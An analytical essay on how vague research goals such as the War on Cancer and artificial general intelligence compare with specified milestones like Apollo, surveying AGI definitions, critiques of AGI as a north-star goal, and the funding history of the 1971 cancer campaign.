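# How vague grand goals steer research, and what that means for artificial general intelligence

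## Vague goals, specified milestones and artificial general intelligence

Governments, charities and companies often fund research to achieve one large practical aim, such as curing cancer, landing people on the Moon, simulating a human brain or building a machine with general intelligence. Policy scholars call this mission-oriented research, because its funders organize it around a stated aim rather than a discipline such as chemistry. In *The public research system and the issue of directionality*, the economist Dominique Foray counts any large policy as a mission if it concentrates support on a particular technological achievement or social objective, including the training and infrastructure that go with it.

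A vague goal is a declared aim with no agreed test of whether anyone has reached it. A specified milestone is a target with a stated measure, pass mark, deadline and judge. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the declared aim of several of the largest AI companies, is a vague goal. The term usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on which tasks, how well the machine must do them and who judges. People disagree about whether this vagueness helps or harms the field, and AGI can be compared with older missions.

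### Four questions to ask of a goal

How well a goal is specified depends on whether it is clear what observers would measure, what result would count as success, by what date, and who decides. Apollo, the American Moon program, had an answer to all four questions. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth before the decade was out. The War on Cancer, the popular name for the expansion of American cancer research under a law that President Richard Nixon signed in 1971, had a much less clearly specified goal.

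| Goal | Measure | Pass mark | Deadline | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | A crewed Moon landing and return | One person lands and comes home alive | End of the 1960s | The US government, with the whole world watching |
| War on Cancer | None agreed; deaths, survival and new cases are all candidates | None | 1976, in a resolution of Congress | None named |
| AGI | Several rival ones | None agreed | None, only forecasts | None for the field as a whole |

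The cancer row shows why a deadline alone does not specify a goal. In 1970 Congress called for the conquest of cancer by 1976, the country's bicentennial. A panel judging the result at the end of 1976 would have had few criteria besides the date. Cancer is a large family of diseases. If deaths from childhood leukemia fell while deaths from lung cancer rose, that might count as progress or failure depending on the measure, and nobody had chosen one in advance.

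A goal can also be testable without a deadline. Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. They had set no date, but they knew what would count as a proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) recounts that AI systems helped to produce a proof in November 2026, which a computer could check step by step. A goal is testable when it specifies what is measured, what result counts as success and who judges it. A deadline mostly adds pressure and gives funders a point at which to stop paying.

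AGI does badly on all four questions, and people who work toward it admit this. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, states that no clear framework exists for measuring how close AI has come to that goal. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and has pursued AGI for a quarter of a century, is a co-author. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls the timeline to AGI "uncertain" in its charter. Executives do offer forecasts, but no program fails because a forecast was wrong.

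### Why Apollo and the Manhattan Project are poor models

People who want faster progress on a social problem often call for a new Apollo program or Manhattan Project. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, argue that both are the wrong model for most of what governments now want from research. They don't object to missions as such, but they think designers of new programs would learn more from the case studies their article introduces, which cover defense, farming, health and energy research, than from either of those two.

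The argument rests on how unusual the two programs were. Each aimed at a single technical capability and was complete once engineers achieved it. The federal government supplied all the money, and the agency that paid for the technology also used it, so nobody had to persuade millions of people to adopt it. A mission against climate change meets none of these conditions. It needs many technologies over several decades, private investors have to supply part of the funds, and each new device must compete with one already in use and backed by a powerful industry. It also requires changes that a government agency can't bring about by placing orders with contractors. Foray quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1996 that cutting emissions means changing how people heat their homes, cook and drive, and how farmers feed their cattle.

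For missions of this broader kind, Foray and colleagues recommend steady long-term support, competition among several technical approaches and wide sharing of results. They advise against betting on a one-time breakthrough. If they are right, some goals are vague because they are too broad for a single test of success, not because of an oversight, and imposing such a test would replace the goal with a narrower one.

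Apollo's clear goal also had a drawback. In Foray's later account, the model depends on central command, a single public agency as coordinator and sole buyer, and a preference for applied over basic research. Success is easy to judge because the program either hits the government's target or misses it, but producing knowledge useful to others becomes secondary. Foray cites a 2023 study by Kantor and Whalley, who found that Apollo-era NASA spending boosted local economies about as much as ordinary government spending does. They detected no technology spillovers from contractors to neighboring firms. This is one study of local effects, and evidence on missions in general is thin because nobody can observe the same country without its mission.

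A project can have an exact target without central command, though. The developers of COVID-19 vaccines had a clear and urgent task, and regulators to satisfy, yet Foray describes their work as a decentralized contest among large companies, start-ups and universities. He doubts that an Apollo-style program would have done better, since it would have reduced the variety of approaches. Writing an exact target is not easy either. Foray and colleagues cite the Progressive Automotive X Prize, a competition for highly fuel-efficient cars, whose organizers revised the winning criteria several times.

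The pursuit of AGI looks more like the later missions than like Apollo. Private companies supply much of the money, and outside customers decide whether to use what those companies build. Reaching the goal would probably not end the work. The researchers who first took up the term expected machines to surpass human ability, and one of them, Ben Goertzel, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

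### Where the term came from

Researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, already hoped for machines with human-level intelligence, but the term "artificial general intelligence" came decades later. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on military technologies to mean systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could serve in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His usage did not spread. In 2001 Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same term to Goertzel as the title for a book, which Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007.

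They wanted the term because they thought the field had become too timid. Funding and confidence had collapsed in what researchers call an AI winter, and most of those who remained worked on narrow problems. Anyone who raised the idea of a machine that really thinks risked being dismissed as "a nutcase", Goertzel told Musser. The name identified a small group who still meant to build such machines. Vagueness did little harm for that purpose, since the name only had to indicate a direction and could leave the endpoint open. It became a problem when companies, investors and governments began to treat AGI as an event with a date.

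### Five definitions

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This at least suggests a measure, because economists can list occupations and wages. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) criticises the definition because some abilities that people associate with intelligence have no clear market price, and because legal or social barriers might keep a system from doing a job it is capable of. OpenAI has also spoken of AI "generally smarter than humans", which is even harder to test. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, asked in comments to Information Age which humans that meant, at what tasks, and with which tools. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company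 had published new principles by April 2026 that put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did.

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter offered a mathematical definition in 2007. They treat intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, in the summary by Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

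The sum runs over every computable environment μ that gives rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. Every environment counts toward the agent's score, but simpler ones count for more because each extra bit of program length halves the weight. The formula doesn't refer to people, so it gives a score but no threshold to reach. No algorithm can compute K in general, so researchers can at best approximate the score.

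Morris and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, replaced the single finish line with five rungs. They compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

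To qualify for a level as a general system, an AI must reach that standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. This is the closest any of the five definitions comes to a pass mark, but it is incomplete because Morris and colleagues deliberately don't specify the tasks or the share of them that a system must pass. Their levels do show how much other people's definitions differ. They place OpenAI's charter at Exceptional, Legg's early definition at Competent, and the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig at Emerging. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGI.

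Legg now also uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, a summary of an interview with him, presents this as a standard that is neither too high nor too low. A minimal AGI would have to do these tasks without obvious gaps, but it would not have to match a trained chemist at chemistry.

Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, asks for much more. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he wants human-level cognition across the full range of abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test". Engineers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Physicists could judge whether the model had passed. But hardly any human could pass,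 so the test is far harder than Legg's standard, and success would be evidence of originality in physics more than of breadth. The test would also be hard to run properly, because any later physics in the training text would spoil the result.

### One system, several verdicts

The disagreement persists even among people who know what AI can do. As of December 2026, AI systems operate computers, write software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. But according to VentureBeat, people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results.

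OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 led the company's president to say that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the model's published results, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics test, 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on a test of workplace automation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds a test of learning, in which a system has to work out unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes between moves, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

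| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, like the chatbots of 2023 | Breadth, with little demand on quality |
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | How much paid work it can do better than people, and how independently |
| Legg and Hutter | No yes or no available | A score that nobody can compute exactly |
| Morris and colleagues | Emerging at least; higher rungs open | Which tasks the tester includes |
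| Legg's Minimal AGI | Not yet, in Legg's view | Remaining gaps in what people typically do |
| Hassabis | Probably not yet, going by a forecast he made before its release | The full range of human cognition |

Two weeks after Astra's release, Legg called it premature to declare that AGI had arrived (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is only indirect evidence of how he would judge Astra, because Kanchwala reported it in August, before the system came out.

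Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar comparison on the systems of 2024 and 2025. He sorted definitions of AGI into five families and asked which would support the claim that AI was already AGI because it beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance did. Under definitions based on economic substitution, the claim could not be judged without evidence about jobs. The other three families did not support it, including the psychometric approach of *A Definition of AGI*, which gave GPT-5 a score of 57%. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not show how widespread it is. He expects that no amount of new evidence will end the dispute, because calling something intelligent is partly a judgment about which abilities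 matter.

Astra gives that prediction some support. In 2025 the best competition entry on an earlier test in the ARC series scored 24%, and Aguilera Briones could cite the result as a reason to withhold the label "AGI". A year later Astra had outperformed the typical human player on the newer games. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, still does not call Astra AGI. The organization had said when it launched the games that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

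## The case against general intelligence as a research goal

Some researchers conclude from disputes like these that AI needs a different goal, not just a sharper definition of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the fullest version of the argument. Its sixteen authors use "north-star goal" to mean a single distant aim that guides a whole field. They come from universities, companies and nonprofits, and two work at Google, which owns DeepMind.

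Their argument has six premises:

1. AI research reaches the public as products very quickly, so researchers have a special duty to help people tell hype from reality.
2. People disagree about what AGI means, and they disagree partly about values, which more data can't settle.
3. AI research already suffers from six problems, which the authors call traps, that make it harder to choose good goals.
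4. Talk of AGI makes all six worse.
5. Researchers could avoid the traps by choosing goals that are specific and numerous, and by letting more people help to choose them.
6. Improved accounts of AGI would not go far enough.

They conclude that researchers should stop treating AGI as the aim of the field, but they don't propose banning the word or stopping work on general-purpose systems. Borhane Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that the scientific failings they describe exist independently of AGI, and that vague language makes them much worse. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. If AGI adds little to problems that the field would have anyway, dropping it as a goal would achieve little.

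### Six traps

The illusion of consensus arises when people share a word and assume they share an aim. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told President Donald Trump at the White House to expect AGI within his term. Margaret Mitchell, one of the sixteen authors, told Hendrix that she wondered what people who heard this thought he was talking about. A president, an investor and an engineer could all welcome the announcement and each expect a different machine. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that disputed terms can be useful, citing Mulligan and colleagues, who argued in 2016 that disagreement about privacy lets the idea adapt to new technology. The harm comes from hiding the disagreement, which they acknowledge Morris and colleagues avoided by calling for an open examination of the rival views of AGI.

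"Supercharging bad science" covers several faults that result from an imprecise goal. The paper's example is a claim that a model had shown "imagination" because it could link particular objects with their wider visual context. The skill may be real, but calling it imagination requires evidence that the test measures the human faculty. This is an issue of construct validity, although the paper calls it "external validity". Researchers also present open-ended exploration as if it had tested a hypothesis, and they treat a working system as proof of their theory of why it works. Eryk Salvaggio, another of the authors, told Hendrix about the anthropologist Diana Forsythe's study of the people who built expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The builders mainly asked whether the system worked, while a scientist would also ask whether it worked for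 the reasons they had predicted.

Legg and Hutter's formula is an example of presuming value-neutrality, which means presenting a goal as purely technical when it contains political, social or ethical choices. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't say which choices the formula contains, but one is to give simple environments the most weight. Only a very long program could reproduce a hospital ward, so skill at running a ward would count for almost nothing beside skill at noughts and crosses. Leaving human concerns out is a decision about what matters, even if the point was to remove human bias from the measure.

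A goal lottery occurs when incentives, circumstances or luck lead people to adopt a goal that lacks scientific, engineering or social merit. "Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" gives the example of deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, which most of the field neglected for decades while industry put its money into expert systems. But this history also complicates the paper's conclusion, because the people who revived AGI as an aim in the early 2000s were an unfashionable minority too. Fields can adopt or neglect good ideas for bad reasons, so how a goal became popular is little evidence of its merit. The paper's criticism of OpenAI's charter is stronger. The charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which makes market prices the measure of which abilities count, and a company that sells AI has an obvious reason to favor that definition.

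Generality debt takes its name from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts in code that take more work to repair later. Developers incur it when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what the tool is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of input data and performance that surprises people. Mitchell gives the example of training data, where developers collect newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats and call the mixture general. She told Hendrix that nobody can reasonably predict how the system will behave, because nobody has looked closely at what the data contains.

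The last trap, normalized exclusion, keeps communities and whole disciplines from helping to choose goals. The paper's older example is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, an error that still occurred more than eight years after it was first reported. For AGI, the paper cites a reported 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI and Microsoft settled that test between themselves, although the technology is supposed to affect everyone. The cost of computing excludes still more people, since even leading universities have a fraction of the computing power that large companies use.

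### Specificity, pluralism and inclusion

In one of their three recommendations, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues urge researchers to describe their scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific language, so that others can judge whether the goals are worth pursuing. They warn that vague goals allow what they call conceptual arbitrage, in which developers exploit the gap between what a goal means to them and what outsiders take it to mean.

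Under pluralism, the field would pursue many goals in many ways. Investors now concentrate computing power on AGI, and pluralism could mean spreading it more evenly. Under inclusion, end users, people from other disciplines, people affected by the results and the workers who label training data would help choose the goals.

Mitchell once worked at a company that made assistive technology, where the goal was to help people and AGI had no part in it. In the interview with Hendrix, she advised policymakers to ask what a technology should be useful for, and then what someone would have to demonstrate to show that it serves that purpose. This comes close to asking for a specified milestone without a deadline.

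### A system with no standard operating conditions

An engineer who tests a brake first works out the conditions in which it will normally operate, such as speeds, loads and temperatures. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that nobody can do this for AGI, because a system advertised as a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment" has no standard operating conditions to test it against. They call the systems that the race for AGI has already produced "unscoped and thus unsafe" (quoted in Jaiswal, 2025), and urge researchers to work instead on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

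The objection defeats any claim that a system is safe for everything, but it is weaker against general systems themselves. A hospital that wants a language model to summarize patient notes can test it on that task. Testers can also sample from a wide range of tasks, although the results then apply only to tasks like those sampled.

Computer processors are also general-purpose, but engineers can test them against a written list of instructions without knowing which programs customers will run. A language model has no equivalent list, so its maker cannot check every behavior against a specification. Gebru and Torres have a strong point here. But any company that sells a general-purpose model faces the same difficulty, even if it never mentions AGI. The goal of AGI makes the difficulty worse only if it leads companies to build more such systems or to release them with fewer limits on their use.

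Most of their paper is about history. They trace the push for AGI back to twentieth-century eugenics through seven linked ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism. If they are right, this history may help explain why some wealthy backers chose the goal, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can test the resulting systems.

### The political objection

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, focus more on power than on the quality of research. They call AGI a vague signifier for a technology that will somehow bring abundance, and they argue that this vagueness helps executives avoid accountability while collecting private investment and public money. It also makes social problems look like engineering problems. Their examples include Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said that AGI would solve climate change and that there was therefore no need to worry about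 the emissions of AI systems.

Hanna and Bender also see AGI as a cover for abandoning the social contract. The investor Marc Andreessen predicts that AI will "crash wages" and make goods almost free. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has proposed giving everyone a share of computing power, which he calls "universal basic compute". Hanna and Bender connect such promises to two 2025 policies: Stargate, a data-center project announced at the White House, and a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in a funding bill. Salvaggio made a similar argument to Hendrix, saying policymakers should treat AGI as a political proposal and ask whether they would accept it if it came with any other technology.

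Hanna and Bender's evidence shows that powerful people made grand promises, but not how far those promises changed any decision. Legislators who dislike regulation or want data centers in their districts may have made the same decisions without a promise of AGI. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at only one thing, predicting words, which is hard to defend now that AI systems operate computers and prove theorems.

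The $100 billion test shows that vagueness is only part of their complaint. They call the test much better defined than the other definitions of AGI. It has a measure and a pass mark, but it would hardly satisfy anyone who worries that companies define AGI to suit their own finances, because a more precise goal can serve the same interests as a vague one.

### Better definitions

Supporters of AGI can accept much of this and reply that the field needs a better account of its goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they "cannot rule out" efforts that ease the six problems while keeping AGI as a goal. They still prefer to drop the goal, for three reasons. People often embrace AGI because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with pluralism. The term also has a cultural significance that no definition can remove, so interested parties will keep projecting utopia or catastrophe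 onto it. And communities that pursue AGI tend to lose sight of what people need.

The point about culture is the most convincing of the three. After Morris and colleagues published a careful set of levels of AGI in 2023, executives and politicians kept speaking of AGI as a single event. But this argument is about public language, and a laboratory could stop using the word in public while keeping the same research goal. The argument from pluralism is weaker than it looks, because a field can have one leading goal and still fund others to varying degrees.

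Aguilera Briones bases his prediction that new evidence won't end the dispute on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's account of "essentially contested concepts", such as those of art and politics. Competent speakers go on disputing these concepts because the words for them both describe and praise. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" has several features of such a concept, though he does not claim that it meets all of Gallie's conditions. A committee could still fix a definition for one purpose, such as a contract or a law, but it could not make everyone else accept that the definition captures what they value.

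Other critics of AGI want to replace it with a different goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that a goal must be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and they conclude that none of the AGI definitions they survey meets all three requirements. They reject OpenAI's definition because a tester would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks, and Legg and Hutter's because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They propose instead AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns.

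Goldfeder and colleagues base much of their case on the claim that people are not general either. Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Their own goal has a clearer measure than most definitions of AGI, but they set no pass mark for learning speed and do not define "utility", their criterion for which tasks count.

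*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), which appeared four months before GPT-6 Astra, argues that researchers should first develop the intermediate abilities on which any AGI would depend. It describes this argument as "not anti-AGI; it is anti-shortcut". No definition of AGI could answer this objection, because it concerns the order of work, but evidence could settle the dispute.

### Driving to the Bay Area

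Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, suggested in June 2026 that a vague goal may do little harm until researchers are close to reaching it. He compared pursuing AGI to driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York knows to head west and can travel for days before deciding between San Francisco and San Jose.

A goal without a finish line can still guide research. When AI systems could only filter spam or read postal codes, "more general" was useful advice under almost any definition. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, agrees that AGI, which she calls a "fuzzy cloud," served well as a direction while it was distant. But she argues in a 2026 essay that today's systems are inside the cloud, since they meet some definitions and fall far short of others. The conflicting verdicts on Astra support her argument. She recommends naming the particular change one has in mind, such as AI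 that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

The comparison also assumes that the destinations lie in roughly the same direction, as San Francisco and San Jose do from New York. Different definitions of AGI may call for different research. Someone who wants to automate paid work can collect examples of that work and train a system on them, while someone who wants a system that learns unfamiliar tasks quickly has reason to look for other methods. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend systems that build an internal model of the world over those that predict the next piece of text, partly because they have a different goal. Toner adds that AI abilities are now very uneven, which makes it likely that systems will meet the various definitions at very different times.

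Irving's comparison doesn't answer criticism like Hanna and Bender's. They object to the pursuit of general intelligence and to who chose that goal, so a precise definition would not change their minds.

### Which traps come from vagueness

Two thought experiments help separate the effects of a goal's vagueness from those of its dominance. In the first, everyone agrees on an exact test for AGI, and the field still pursues AGI above all else. In the second, AGI stays vague but becomes one goal among many.

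| Trap | AGI with an exact, agreed test | AGI vague, but one goal among many |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | Mostly gone, though people may still disagree about whether AGI is desirable | Remains among those who use the word, with less at stake |
| Supercharging bad science | Eases, because claims about AGI could fail | Remains wherever researchers use loose concepts |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Could get worse, since an official score looks objective | Remains for any goal that hides its values |
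| Goal lottery | Remains | Eases, because one lucky goal no longer takes most of the money |
| Generality debt | Eases only if the test names actual uses | Remains for anyone who sells general-purpose tools |
| Normalized exclusion | Remains | Eases, though computing stays expensive |

Only the illusion of consensus and part of the bad science follow directly from vagueness. The goal lottery and exclusion could arise with any dominant goal, even a perfectly specified one. Apollo, for example, had an exact target, but a president and Congress chose it without asking most of the scientists whose budgets it affected. Generality debt comes mainly from the decision to build tools without a fixed purpose. The case against AGI therefore combines two objections, that the goal is unclear and that it dominates research too much, and better definitions address only the first.

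The recommendations for specificity and pluralism can also conflict. The more exactly a funder states what it will pay for, the fewer approaches qualify. A vague term can include people with quite different aims, as "AGI" has included those who want a machine that works like a brain, an efficient learner, or an automated workforce. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can avoid the conflict if specificity applies to each project and pluralism to the field as a whole, so that each team states its own test and no single test applies to everyone. Their call for "multiple specific" goals suggests that they mean this.

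Without AGI as a shared goal, somebody would still have to decide how to divide computing power among projects. Choosing between a better protein model and a better reading aid requires a broader standard, and such standards tend to be vague. The authors suggest that if the field needs a unifying goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, since it has no measure, pass mark, deadline or judge, but it has the advantage that people already know how to study whether a particular tool helps its users. The authors suggest using democratic deliberation to settle disagreements about whom to help first, but they don't describe how it would set a research budget.

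### An argument without measurements

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue from concepts and examples and do not measure how much the goal of AGI worsens any of the six problems. Some of their examples have little to do with AGI. The software that mislabeled photographs was built for a narrow task, and researchers chase high benchmark scores in many parts of machine learning. To test the fourth premise, someone could compare papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that don't, and check how often each group's claims replicate. It would be harder to separate the goal's influence on funding from that of profit and cheaper hardware, even with good data on how AI research has narrowed.

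One of the critics' predictions has come true. In March 2025 Mitchell told Hendrix that organizations would soon declare AGI achieved because so much money had gone into it, and OpenAI's president declared it achieved in September 2026. His announcement is weaker evidence for the motive she gave, since Astra's results gave him other grounds for the claim.

It is also uncertain whether researchers treat AGI as their north star. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) describes AGI and human-level AI as one of the dominant visions of AI's future. Yet 77% of experts polled by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, preferred to prioritize AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI. One of the sixteen authors cites this figure in Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. The first option is hard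 to reject as worded, and someone who chose it might still want AGI eventually. But if most researchers already put other aims first, a paper telling them to abandon AGI is partly addressed to the wrong people. The goal's influence would then come mainly from the companies and investors that fund the largest projects.

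## How a vague goal raises money and shifts priorities

Anyone who wants to redirect a field of research has to win over the people who control the budget, and then the researchers. A vague goal helps most with the first group, because people who want quite different things can all support a cure for cancer or a machine that thinks without first settling their differences. Researchers then describe their work so that it fits the goal. The supporters' differences return once there is money to divide, usually as a dispute over who decides what the goal means.

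A vague promise attracts many backers because supporters who would quarrel over an exact plan can agree on a loose one. Eric Eisenberg, a scholar of organizational communication, made this argument in 1984. He used the term "strategic ambiguity" to describe leaders deliberately choosing words that people can read in several ways. Such wording also lets a leader later deny having promised anything in particular.

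In a 1993 thesis that helped to found the sociology of expectations, the sociologist Harro van Lente studied how promises about technology turn into requirements. Researchers in this field treat forecasts as changing behavior whether or not they come true. Engineers say that a technology could do something, and funders and rivals come to believe them. Laboratories then have to pursue it, because a laboratory that ignores it risks falling behind and one that has taken money for it must show progress.

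Arie Rip and Jan-Peter Voss (2013) wrote about umbrella terms, which are broad names, such as nanotechnology, that cover many lines of research and connect them to something policymakers want. Scientists put existing work under the umbrella, agencies set up programs with the same name, and people start to argue about what belongs there. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, treats this breadth as an advantage. Nanotechnology covered so many things that several American agencies could each fund some of it without interfering with one another, and they then shared responsibility for the results.

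### Selling the conquest of cancer

The philanthropist Mary Lasker did more than anyone to bring about the National Cancer Act of 1971. Her papers include a memorandum, *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, which proposes making the conquest of cancer a national goal for 1976. The memorandum says that drugs worked against only four or five minor forms of cancer, and that cancer "is really a group of diseases". Yet a few paragraphs later it refers to a single "answer" that would save 300,000 lives a year. It also compares about $200 million for cancer research with about $5 billion for space, where a well-funded national goal had put men on the Moon.

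The proposed commission shows how many kinds of people the promise could bring together. It was to include a Rockefeller, the chairman of IBM, the head of the auto workers' union, two generals, the president of a television network and Jonas Salk, who developed the first polio vaccine. Readers more interested in the economy had estimates of $3 billion in extra national product and $450 million in extra tax revenue.

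*Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) describes how a small, well-connected group of private citizens got the law passed even though the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, and most biomedical scientists opposed it. The scientists knew how long it takes to turn a laboratory finding into a treatment, and how often the attempt fails. *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2024) quotes Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher whom the memorandum proposed for the commission, comparing an all-out search for a cure to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

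Politicians had little reason to resist. A Senate panel that Lasker had helped to choose reported in December 1970. Time's *The Politics of Cancer* describes the panel's plan as $6 billion over ten years and a new cancer authority, modeled on NASA and independent of the NIH. On January 22, 1971, President Nixon asked for an extra $100 million for cancer research. Three days later Senator Edward Kennedy, a possible rival for the presidency, and Senator Jacob Javits introduced a bill based on the panel's plan. The Senate passed its version 79 to 1, and the House passed another 350 to 5. In December Nixon signed a compromise that left the National Cancer Institute (NCI) inside the NIH but gave the NCI's director special powers.

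Funding then rose quickly. The Cancer Letter, a newsletter that covers the institute, reports that its budget grew from $181 million to $378 million during Carl Baker's three years as director, which ended in 1972. The budget reached $589 million in 1974, after courts forced the administration to release funds it had withheld. By July 1975 it was $725 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Staff Recommends Moving Cooperative Groups Into DCT, Increase Funding, Switch Emphasis* (1975).

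Scientists had feared central control, but much of the increase went to projects they had proposed themselves. Spending on research grants, which mostly let scientists follow their own ideas, tripled from $72 million in 1970 to $217.7 million in 1974, according to figures in The Cancer Letter. The 1974 total was more than the institute's whole budget in any year before 1971, and more than twice the $95 million it spent that year on research contracts, in which it specified the work. Money raised for a war on cancer therefore funded a good deal of ordinary biology, which helps explain why some of the campaign's best results had little to do with the goal of a cure by 1976.

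### The search for a human cancer virus

The institute did try central direction in its virus programs, which began in 1964 and grew after the Act. Baker, in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute’s Viruses and Cancer Programs*, traces the idea behind them to 1953, when other scientists confirmed Ludwik Gross's finding that a virus could cause leukemia in mice. If viruses also caused human cancers, a vaccine might prevent them. A vaccine was a much more specific aim than conquering cancer, and the institute's managers planned for it with methods from the defense industry. They used contracts to buy research materials, including standardized cell lines, virus samples and laboratory animals.

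By 1973 there were so many complaints that the institute's advisory board asked Norton Zinder to lead a review. His committee found that the program had distributed $42 million through 131 contracts in fiscal 1972, an average of about $320,000 each. The institute's other virus research received $7 million through 100 grants, or about $70,000 each. Many contract reviewers also held contracts, and until June 1973 contractors often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* quotes the committee's view that the targets had "become fuzzy" since 1964 while the money kept growing, so that the program "seems to have become an end in itself".

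The members of Zinder's committee thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers and that the institute was spending about the right amount on virology, but they objected to who controlled the spending. They wanted outside scientists to hold a majority on the review groups and every contract to end within three years so that anyone could compete for the money.

Another, wider disagreement was over what "conquest" meant. Many cancer biologists wanted research on prevention, while Nixon and his allies spoke of a cure. In November 1973 the advisory board passed a resolution naming cigarettes as a prime factor in the rise of lung cancer and asked for it to be publicized. Four months later the White House had done nothing with it, and the board decided to call its own press conference. Henrekson and colleagues argue that the preference for treatment persisted. Between 2000 and 2010 the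 institute's budget grew from $3.3 billion to $5.1 billion, while the share for prevention fell from 11% to 7%. Prevention received about $360 million in both years, so almost none of the increase went to it.

### Did the War on Cancer work?

Congress had not chosen a measure of success. In 1986, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, John Bailar and Elaine Smith proposed using the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined, which removes the effect of an aging population. That rate had risen between 1950 and 1982, and they concluded that the country was losing the war on cancer. Patients were surviving longer after diagnosis, but earlier detection can lengthen that time even if the patient dies on the same day as before. Bailar and Smith wanted research to shift from treatment to prevention.

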